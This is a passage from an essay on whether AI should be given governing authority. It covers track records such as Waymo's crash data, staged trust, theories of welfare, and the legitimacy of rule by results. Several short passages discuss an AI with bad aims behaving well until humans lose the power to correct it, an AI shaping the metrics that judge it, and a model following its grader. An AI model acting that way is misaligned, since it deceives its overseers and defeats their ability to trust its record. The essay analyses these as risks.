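Supporters of giving AI more control often point to self-driving cars, and Axios attributed this reasoning to Amodei and others at Anthropic. There is now strong evidence that these cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It calculates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had in the same areas.

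The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, found a smaller but still large difference in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than people. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars did slightly worse than people. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

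Waymo's published city figures through March 2026 are a good test of the rule of three. They show no serious-injury crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

| City | Million miles driven | Highest plausible rate (3/*n*) per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

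All three records are spotless, but only the Los Angeles record is long enough to show that the cars do better than people. Deaths are rarer still, so comparing death rates takes even more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo's fleet had driven about that far in total by this summer.

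Then, on 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed construction zone on a Californian freeway. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state also cited a car that had tried to get around police vehicles slowing the traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in every city. It had also stopped them after similar incidents in May, but the corrections it made then did not solve the problem.

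Waymo's long record was little help here, because its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. The three cars in the construction zone were not independent trials either, since they ran the same company's software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so many of the recorded miles may describe a different technology from today's. This problem would be worse for an AI in government, because companies now replace their models within months, and one model's good record might not justify trusting the next.

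Waymo's self-driving cars show that a track record can justify trust when failures are common, small and easy to count. The cars had more than 150 crashes with injuries by March, enough to measure a crash rate and learn from the mistakes, and police records give a rate for human drivers to compare it with. When something went wrong on the freeways, a regulator could withdraw permission within a week. But a permanent collapse of human welfare could happen only once, and nobody could use it to improve the next version.

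### What waiting costs

People would go on dying while an AI built up its record. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that 170,000 people die each day worldwide and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. A superintelligence that cured ageing could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building it carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy rises as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. If the AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three.

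Waiting can still make sense if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. In most of Bostrom's calculations, the best delay is a few years at most. It is longest when research progresses slowly but still fast enough to be worth waiting for. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year generally lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life then count for less. In many versions, he favours building the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years, since researchers can learn most by studying the system itself.

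The benefit of a pause depends on what people learn during it. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the AI is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 10 per cent yearly risk of collapse. Handing decisions to it at once is worth about 3,790 units on average, less than the 5,000 from keeping human institutions for ever. If ten years of research would reveal which kind of AI it is, waiting to decide is worth about 5,610. A test that only separates terrible systems from passable ones would be worth much less. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe passes each test 90 per cent of the time and one with a 20 per cent risk passes 80 per cent of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes them.

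Bostrom also argues that old, sick and poor people should prefer an earlier date than others, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worst off therefore has a reason to hurry. This is a serious point in favour of the argument from the human record, since a delay would do the most harm to the people whom present institutions fail.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has less time to wait than many people, calls Bostrom's position AI accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are already alive, so it leaves out the loss of all future generations if humanity goes extinct. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom stresses that other important factors would have to be considered before deciding which date is best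 overall.

More importantly, Bostrom is asking when to build a superintelligence, not whether to put it in charge, and most of the benefits he counts are cures that an AI adviser could also supply. Suppose that 25 of the 30 extra units of welfare in the example would come from cures and advice, and only five from putting the AI in charge. If advice carried no risk, the handover would be worthwhile only if its yearly risk were below 0.08 per cent, and showing that would take a clean record of 3,750 years. Advice from a superintelligence would carry some risk, and the two risks might be closer than this assumes. But only the deaths that an adviser could not prevent count against delaying a handover.

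### Trust in stages

Utah is already extending trust to an AI in stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue first prescriptions for acne. Under the plan, described in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two doctors must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards. After that, doctors check a monthly 10 per cent sample and every case with a side effect. To move up a stage, the AI must agree with doctors 95 per cent of the time and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing.

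Meeting the zero-harm condition would prove less than it seems to. In the first stage, doctors would stop a dangerous prescription, so a clean record would reflect their judgment as well as the AI's. Even if the AI alone treated 500 patients without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 people in every million. The plan is reasonable mainly because acne treatments were already known to be low-risk and the state can end the pilot.

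An earlier Utah pilot lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Doctors check the first 250 renewals of each class of drug and about a tenth of later ones, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard of the agreement only afterwards. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Six months later the state allowed Nolla to go further and issue new prescriptions. How well stages protect people depends on how well officials judge when to move to the next one, and here the state's own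 medical experts thought officials had moved too fast.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed developing superintelligence itself in stages. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, but they did not say where it should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

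One proposal is to measure ability by perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, and a lower score is better. But a score for predicting text could miss much of what makes a model capable, such as skills it learns through reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity might then lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made OpenAI's o3 follow its grader more closely.

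Even a perfect measure of ability would only tell people when to stop and check. They would still need evidence that the next system's aims were good, and the previous system's record would be evidence of this only to the extent that the two were alike. Increasing ability in small steps helps, because a slightly stronger system is more likely to resemble the last one. But at the final step of a handover, people lose the power to correct the AI, however small the increase in ability. An AI with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until then, and if its record under supervision would be the same as a good AI's, the record can't help people tell which kind they have.

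### An AI that could shape its own record

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a record becomes harder to judge as the AI becomes more capable, even if the AI is trying to do its job. People judge a central bank by comparing inflation with the bank's target, and legislators have economists who can check the bank's explanations. A far more capable AI could "anticipate and shape the same metrics" used to judge it. It might also change the world so much that nobody could work out what would have happened without it.

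The AI could make its record look better than it should without falsifying anything. If a government judged it by household surveys of hunger, an AI that could predict when and where interviewers would call could send food there just beforehand, and every answer would be true. It could also choose policies that harm things nobody measures, as the planner's policies harmed freedom in the 90-unit example. Rost adds that people could try to find better measures, but the AI might be the only one able to tell whether those measures captured what people cared about.

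This objection is weaker for results that people can easily check without the AI's help. Parents know whether their child is alive, and independent interviewers could ask them. It would be much harder to check whether people were content for good reasons, or whether a policy would still look wise in 50 years. Rost himself accepts that when the gap in ability is moderate, people can often judge an authority by its results, as they do with central banks and public health agencies.

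A government could make the record more informative by choosing at random which provinces the AI runs first and leaving the others under human officials. If people outside the AI's control counted deaths in both groups, they would have a fair comparison. But the comparison would end once the AI ran every province, and any later decline in the AI's performance would be much harder to detect.

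## Who should judge what is good for people

Almost everyone agrees that fewer children should die, so people could judge an AI by child mortality without agreeing on what welfare is. But an AI in charge of a country's health and poverty policy would also face choices that people disagree about, such as how to weigh a gain for the poor against a larger gain for the rich. It might predict the effects of each policy far better than any minister, but whether it would also be a better judge of what is good for people depends partly on what welfare is.

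### Pleasure, desires and objective goods

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into the three usual kinds. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by their length and intensity. If he was right, an outsider with good enough instruments could know a woman's welfare better than she does, because people misremember what they enjoyed and mispredict what they will enjoy. Her own opinion about what makes her life good would not count. As the blog post *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) points out, hedonists must say that someone who cares more about truth than happiness is wrong about her own good, however carefully she has thought about it.

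Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you whatever experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would never know they weren't real. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want, for example, to write a novel, not just feel as if they had. Hedonists can reply that this reluctance is a useful habit, since people who chase pleasure directly tend to get less of it. A superintelligence might be able to build such a machine, and if it were a hedonist, it would have a reason to plug everyone in.

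Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Their view spread with welfare economics, because economists can observe choices but not pleasures. People usually know their own desires best, but some desires are a bad guide to a person's good. A furious teenager may want to shoot himself to spite his mother. A man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood may choose to stay only because he doesn't know what life outside is like. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. An outsider who knows more could then judge what is good for a person better than she can, although the standard would still be her own desires.

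The third kind of theory lists things that are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them, typically including knowledge, friendship and health. Critics call these theories élitist because an outsider with a better list could know what is good for her better than she does. One reply is to count a good only when the person also wants or enjoys it. Another is to put running one's own life on the list, so that overruling her is always bad for her in at least one way.

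All three theories thus allow that an outsider could know best what is good for someone, but none implies that the outsider is entitled to interfere. Someone could hold a very elitist theory of welfare and still oppose all interference with adults for their own good.

### Mill's case for a person's own judgement

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain people who harm others but should not force adults to act for their own good. When an adult's conduct affects only himself, others may advise him and even press their advice on him, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill's main reasons were that a person cares about his own life more than others do and knows far more about it than they can. He also argued that officials have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the case, and that the public tends to mistake its own tastes for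 other people's good.

These reasons apply to human officials and neighbours. A superintelligence that had read a woman's messages and medical records might predict her reactions better than she could, and it wouldn't need to treat her as an average case. Mill's argument from knowledge would therefore weaken as AI improved. But he also held that it is the "privilege and proper condition" of an adult to interpret experience in his own way, and better AI would not weaken that reason. If he is right, a life that someone else has chosen for her lacks something even if it was the best choice available.

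Mill allowed force in some cases. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn him and let him decide. An AI that could reach anyone's phone instantly would nearly always have time to warn them, so by Mill's rule it would have less excuse for force than the officer.

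Mill's rule gives little guidance on food or hospital budgets, because giving grain to one district affects another, and somebody has to decide for both. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for most of his adult life, also made an exception to the rule. He thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern people he called "barbarians", provided that it improved them. The gap in ability between a superintelligence and any human would be far wider than the one Mill imagined between Britain and India, so an AI that followed his reasoning could apply the exception to everyone.

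### How hardship changes what people want

Mill's view is hardest to defend for people who have had very little. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with a life of misfortune "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations than others". Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of very sick people who say, and believe, that their health is fine. Sen drew on a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal.

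An AI that tried to satisfy as many preferences as possible would give such people little, because they ask for little. It could also meet its goal by persuading people to want less. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the general difficulty that preferences can't provide a stable standard of welfare when they are changing. If an AI talked a village out of wanting a school, this would be a success by the villagers' new preferences but a failure by their old ones.

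Sen's answer was to look at what people are able to do and be. Robeyns and Byskov (2025), in *The Capability Approach*, define capabilities as the things a person can achieve if she chooses, such as being well nourished, being educated or travelling. Functionings are the capabilities she has realised. A woman who is fasting and a woman who is starving may eat equally little, but only the fasting woman could choose to eat. Income is a poor measure of capability because people differ in what they can do with the same income. A disabled man may need costly equipment to get about, and a pregnant woman needs more of some nutrients to stay healthy.

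Under this approach, an outsider judges what opportunities a person has, and the person decides which to use. An AI could check whether a woman can read, see a doctor or leave home alone, rather than rely on how contented she says she is. Somebody must still choose which capabilities matter and how much. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed a list of ten, while Sen declined to fix a list and wanted each society to discuss the question.

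Adaptive preferences are real, but the idea is dangerous because a powerful decision-maker could use it to dismiss any objection as the product of a hard life. A safer way to test whether a preference is adaptive is to give people the opportunity they say they don't want and see whether they change their minds. This takes longer, but it lets people prove the AI wrong.

### Three policies and four rankings

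Suppose a poor group has a welfare of 10 and an equally large rich group has 100. Policy X would add 5 to the poor group, and policy Y would add 12 to the rich group. If a planner simply adds up welfare, Y is better, with a total of 122 against 115.

Many people think that a gain matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. A planner can allow for this by adding up the square roots of welfare instead. X then adds √15 − √10 = 0.71, and Y adds √112 − √100 = 0.58, so X is better. Y would have to add about 14.7 to the rich group to be as good as X. If the planner cared only about the worst off, no gain to the rich would make Y as good as X.

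Policy Z would add 8 to the poor group's pleasure by overriding its members' considered wishes. For example, it might move hill farmers into comfortable flats that they have repeatedly refused, but where they would enjoy life more. Z does more for them than X if welfare is pleasure, but it may harm them if welfare is getting what one wants. Suppose Z lowers their welfare by 2 on the second theory, while the effects of X and Y don't depend on which theory is used.

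| | Adding up welfare | Adding up square roots |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare is pleasure | Y (+12), Z (+8), X (+5) | Z (+1.08), X (+0.71), Y (+0.58) |
| Welfare is satisfied desires | Y (+12), X (+5), Z (−2) | X (+0.71), Y (+0.58), Z (−0.33) |

Each policy comes first in at least one of the four rankings. A planner who counted running one's own life as a good in itself would also have to put a number on it. Z would then beat X only if the farmers' loss of control over where they live counted for less than 3 units.

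Comparing these figures also requires measuring one person's welfare on the same scale as another's. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, discuss the objection that desire theories can't make sense of such comparisons. A rich man's choices show which options he prefers, but he would make the same choices if all his welfare figures were a third as large. Y would then add 4 instead of 12, and X would have the higher total even in a plain sum.

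A superintelligence could predict the effects of all three policies perfectly and still not know which ranking to use. More intelligence would help it choose only if one ranking is correct and there is a way to find out which.

### Whether there is a fact to discover

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes or wants. If they are right, there may be a correct way to weigh the poor against the rich, and a superintelligence might discover it the way it might discover a proof. Anti-realists deny this. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 26 per cent towards anti-realism, so expert opinion gives realism some support but doesn't settle the matter.

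Many anti-realists think that what a person should do depends in the end on what she cares about, perhaps after careful reflection. *Subjectivism and moral authority* finds such views plausible but asks whether they can explain the authority that morality seems to have. It considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. If what one should do depends only on what one cares about, this AI need not be mistaken about anything when it prefers paperclips to human lives. Likewise, a superintelligence that preferred the plain sum to the square roots would just have different priorities from people, rather than knowledge they lacked.

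A superintelligent AI could improve people's moral views by correcting factual mistakes and pointing out contradictions. Someone who opposes cash payments because he thinks the poor will waste them may change his mind when he learns how they spend the money. But two people can agree on every fact about two options and still choose differently.

Gabriel thinks the dispute between moral realists and anti-realists matters less for AI than it seems to, because developers can only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value. He also thinks it very unlikely that any current moral theory is the whole truth, since each has implications that nearly everyone finds hard to accept. His first point is a good one about the systems developers build today. It is less convincing as a reply to people who want a superintelligence in charge because it would understand morality better than its makers,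 since their hope depends on there being moral truths to discover.

An AI that was unsure which theory was true couldn't simply average their scores. Y is better than X by 7 on a plain sum, but X is better by 0.13 on a sum of square roots. If the AI gave each view a 50 per cent chance and averaged the numbers, Y would win easily. But if all the square roots were multiplied by 100, X would win, even though the second view's ranking would be unchanged. The AI would have to decide how much a unit on one view is worth on the other, which neither view specifies.

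### Deferring to a moral expert

The philosopher Sarah McGrath has pointed out that people can check a weather forecaster against the next day's weather but have no independent way to check a moral expert. They can only compare the expert's judgements with their own. This complicates the argument that, if there are moral facts and a superintelligence knows them, people should defer to it as they do to a good doctor. If an AI told them that an action was right and they disagreed, they couldn't tell from the disagreement alone who was mistaken.

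The AI could offer arguments, and people might come to agree after thinking them through, as many people did when they came to oppose slavery. But their agreement would be weaker evidence that the AI was right, because a superintelligence might also be able to persuade them of something false.

Alison Hills, another philosopher, thinks that people who defer to a moral expert, even a reliable one, lack moral understanding. She imagines a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong only because a friend told her. The belief may be true, but the woman doesn't understand why, and she couldn't work out what to do in a slightly different case. Understanding matters less when other people's lives are at stake. A hungry family needs food, whether or not the minister understands why they are owed it. But officials who can't follow the AI's moral reasoning can't notice when it goes wrong, which is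 a practical reason to want understanding as well as correct answers.

### What people would want if they knew more

Some philosophers avoid the need for moral facts by making each person's own values the standard, corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning. The best-known version is Peter Railton's, which *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) explains and criticises. On Railton's account, what is good for a man is what an ideal version of himself would want him to want in his actual situation. This ideal version knows everything relevant about the man's circumstances, grasps it vividly and reasons without error.

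The last step matters because the adviser has different tastes. A labourer with little schooling may have an adviser who has learned advanced mathematics and come to love hard theorems, but these would do nothing for the labourer. The adviser therefore has to ask what would suit someone in the labourer's position.

A superintelligence could perhaps predict what a fully informed adviser would recommend, if the idea of such an adviser makes sense. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser must know what each is like from the inside. If he remembers the other lives he has lived, he can't experience the life of a farmer who has never imagined living any other way. If he forgets each life before the next and recovers all the memories at the end, he may find that he judged the same life differently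 at different times, with no obvious reason to trust one judgement over the others.

Connie Rosati made two related objections, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review. The first is that people may not care what their adviser wants. For example, a woman might hurt her friends by freely pointing out their faults, and lack the empathy to mind. Her adviser must have empathy to understand the friends' discomfort, but she may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary chocolate lover. The second objection concerns choices about what kind of person to be, such as whether to become attentive to others or deliberately insensitive. Anyone able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that she had no character of her own on which to base a preference.

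Norlin replies that this shows an ideal adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that the objections apply only if the adviser must know everything, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knew as much as the woman herself could know. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, likewise suggests no longer requiring that the adviser never make a mistake. These replies seem right, though limited. A fallible adviser who couldn't rank every pair of lives might still give better advice than most people give themselves, but that advice would be a weak basis for overruling anyone.

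Another problem Shemmer raises is what standard the adviser should use. A man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path, but that doesn't make sweeping good for the neighbour. The adviser's wishes might be self-serving in the same way. Philosophers could stipulate that the adviser is benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which is what they were trying to define. Shemmer also imagines an adviser who converts to a religion that the evidence permits but doesn't require, and then wants the actual man he advises to convert too.

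His minimum condition is that someone the man has good reason to trust could see the justification for the advice. Otherwise the advice becomes an imposition. This would be a sensible rule for an AI too. A farmer who couldn't follow the case for moving house might have a sister or a doctor who could. But the rule would exclude any good advice that no human could follow.

David Enoch has questioned why anyone who thinks desires make things good should correct desires at all. People keep a watch's battery charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, and desires that make things good would likewise seem to need no correction. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives an example that suggests an answer. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that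 they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Telling her this gives her a truer picture of what she wants. It is much less clear that the same reasoning justifies the larger changes needed to turn a labourer into his ideal adviser.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation that became MIRI, applies a similar idea to all of humanity in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposes that a superintelligence should act on what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together, wherever our wishes would then agree. In his simplest example, a man named Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not really help him.

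Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong when an AI extrapolates a person's wishes. "Spread" means that the person's future wishes are unpredictable. "Muddle" means that they contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Yudkowsky wants the AI to need much more agreement to steer humanity towards something specific than to prevent a disaster. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants it to stop safely rather than guess.

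On this view, Policy Z could be acceptable or terrible, depending on how much the farmers would have to learn or change before agreeing to it. If they would be glad to move after one visit to the flats, they are like Fred, who picked the wrong box. If they would agree only after ten years of becoming different people, the AI would need far stronger grounds. Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should stop much sooner. When a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because humans are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. He doesn't apply the same rule to an AI because he thinks it would be a different kind of thing and need different precautions.

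That exception is hard to accept without some way to check the AI's extrapolations. A tyrant might also say "You would agree with me if you were wiser," and Yudkowsky himself wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be carrying out Fred's deeper wishes while Fred protested. A more accurate AI would be right about this more often, but Fred would be no better able to tell when it was.

The proposal also depends on people's wishes converging. The rich and the poor might still disagree about some things however much they learned, and the AI would then have to weigh their wishes or do nothing. Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers would have great influence by choosing the starting definition, but he wants the AI to be able to replace it with one humanity prefers. He also wrote that he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

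### Arrow's theorem

An AI could instead ask people to rank the policies and combine their answers. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of doing this is fully satisfactory. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. The rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
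- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

Majority voting can fail to identify a best policy because majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a third of voters rank three policies in the order X, Y, Z; another third rank them Y, Z, X; and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Whichever policy the AI chose, most voters would prefer a different one.

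A points system avoids the circle but breaks the second condition. Suppose five districts give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last. Three rank the policies X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. Y wins with 7 points, ahead of X with 6 and Z with 2. If Z is removed and a first choice earns 1 point, X wins by 3 points to 2, although no district has changed its mind about X and Y. An AI that drew up the list of options could therefore decide the result without changing any votes.

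Arrow proved that no rule meets his conditions, so even a superintelligent AI could not find one. The theorem applies equally to human governments, so it is no argument for leaving decisions with them. Voting can still be useful. For example, majority voting gives a consistent ranking if policies run from low spending to high and each voter likes a policy less the further it is from her favourite.

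The theorem also applies only to rankings. The sum of square roots avoids it by using how much each person gains, which a ranking leaves out. To use that method, though, the AI would need a theory of welfare and a common scale for comparing people. The rankings of X, Y and Z also depended on both. The theorem does mean that an AI could not work out "what the people want" from their preferences without making contestable choices of its own.

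### Fair principles for people who disagree

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, thinks the task is to find principles that people could accept as fair while still disagreeing about other moral questions, rather than to find the true moral theory. He follows John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live even after considering all the evidence. An AI built on one group's morality would impose it on everyone else, even if that morality were correct. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles.

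One is to look for principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Human rights are his best candidate, because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. A right not to be forced from one's home would rule out Z. But the prohibitions almost everyone accepts leave most choices open, and rights to food or health care, which would give an AI more guidance, have less support. Agreement can also be shallow. A review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what those principles required. Companies had written more of the guidelines than any other group, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

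Another way is Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing who they are or what they believe. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, humans to keep some control. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst off most, which would favour X over Y. But the economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue that somebody with an equal chance of being anyone should choose whatever gives the highest average welfare. That would favour Y, where the average is 61, over X, where it is 57.5. People behind the veil might therefore disagree about X and Y, as people do now.

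The third way is to combine people's views directly. Gabriel sees serious difficulties in an AI that adds up everyone's wishes as it goes along, given Arrow's result and the faults of preferences. People could instead debate and vote on the high-level principles and leave only the details to the AI. At an Oxford seminar, Gabriel went further in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), proposing that AI should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports several efforts to collect such principles from representative samples of the public or from the communities most affected. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws up a written constitution for AI from people's reasons and values, and evaluates it partly by Rawls's standard that everyone under its authority should be able to accept it.

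Gabriel's approach is the most practical of these, since people can run a fair process without first agreeing about realism or knowing what their ideal advisers would say. It is not neutral, because it assumes that people are free and equal, and somebody still has to decide who takes part. It also limits a superintelligence's role. If a fair process chose X, an AI that was sure Y was better could argue for Y, but it would have to carry out X.

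### When people's own values are the problem

The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold worry that human values are not good enough for an AI to copy. They write that people are tribal and find it easy to ignore the suffering of strangers. An AI that learned from people could learn that some suffering doesn't matter. Current models already weight lives differently by country when researchers force them to choose. Price and Vold conclude that a safe superintelligence would have to be morally better than the people who built it.

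Price and Vold see two difficulties with letting an AI judge what is good for people. The "getting started" problem is that people would have to tell the AI what to look for, although they are confused about their ideals and disagree about them. The "destination" problem is that an AI which succeeded might restrict people's freedom to behave badly, perhaps so skilfully that nobody noticed. They ask whether people want to live in a "well-curated moral zoo", but grant that losing a freedom can be progress, as when people lost the freedom to keep slaves. Both problems arise even for an AI that allocates a health service's resources. Someone must specify its goals so that it doesn't discriminate, and senior doctors lose some of their discretion even if patients and taxpayers gain.

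This is a difficulty for Gabriel's approach, because voters in a rich country could follow a perfectly fair process among themselves and still choose principles under which foreigners count for very little. Most of the 811 million people in extreme poverty would have no vote in that country. An AI that followed the principles would give foreigners little weight in every decision, but if it corrected the principles, it would be imposing its own morality. A worldwide process would reduce the bias because foreigners would take part, but the countries building the AI would have to agree to be outvoted.

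## Whether better results give a right to decide

Suppose an AI shares people's aims and makes better decisions about food, health and poverty than any government could, and everybody knows it. Many people would say it should decide. Others, including Dario Amodei, would still object that good results can't make its rule legitimate. They disagree about authority, the right to make decisions that bind even people who oppose those decisions. A surgeon may know far more than her patient but has no such authority over him, since he can refuse the operation. A health ministry, however, can tax people who dislike its plans and close a hospital they want to keep.

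### The case for rule by results

The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks nobody has a basic right to a share of political power. A vote gives a person a small amount of power over others, and he thinks only good results, including the protection of people's rights, can justify such power. Parents' authority over small children seems to work this way, since it exists for the child's sake and a court can end it if the parents are cruel. Arneson supports democracy because he expects it to give better results than the alternatives. If an AI gave much better results than democracy, the same reasoning would favour letting the AI decide.

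Instrumentalism, the view that better results give a right to decide, is hard to dismiss when lives are at stake. If a baby dies because a health service lacks a cheap drug, her parents will find little comfort in knowing that a fairly elected parliament set the budget.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man without listening to the evidence, nobody would want the court to enforce the verdict, and Brennan thinks people have a similar complaint against an ignorant electorate. One vote almost never changes a result, so most voters have little reason to study the issues. He favours trying epistocracy, or rule by the informed. In a version he proposed later, everyone votes, takes a short quiz on basic political facts and gives details such as age and income. Statisticians then estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone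 had got full marks, and that becomes the result. A superintelligence could make much better estimates, perhaps without needing a vote.

Hélène Landemore opposes epistocracy, arguing that large and varied groups can reason better than a few experts because their members see different parts of a problem. Rost notes that her argument assumes everyone being compared thinks in broadly human ways. Nobody has shown that it would hold against a superintelligence.

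Joseph Raz gave a more careful account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that an authority is normally legitimate over a person if she is more likely to do what she already has reason to do by following its instructions than by judging for herself. Suppose a nurse must choose between two doses for each patient. She chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time and an AI 97 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 22 per cent of patients, and the AI will be right in about 89 per cent of those cases. Each time the nurse overrules it, she is probably harming the patient. Raz concludes that an authority's instruction should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than being added to them as one more.

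Raz's account would give an AI less power than this example suggests. He holds that authority varies with the person and the subject, so an AI might have it over most nurses' choice of dose but not over a leading pharmacologist's. He also makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as whom to marry. Even if people should obey an AI about drugs, that would not give it any say over whether hill farmers should leave their homes.

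Scott Alexander makes the plainest case. He regards the state as a service provider, which people may automate like any other. Much of what a welfare state does fits this description, and few pensioners mind whether a clerk or a computer works out their pension as long as the amount is right. But customers decide what they want from a service provider and can usually take their money elsewhere. A state also decides what people owe one another and collects it by force. Raising workers' taxes to increase pensions is a decision on behalf of people who disagree, and comparing the state to a business does not explain who has the right to make that decision.

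### From expert to boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to give orders. He imagines saying to such a person, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to rule from knowing better.

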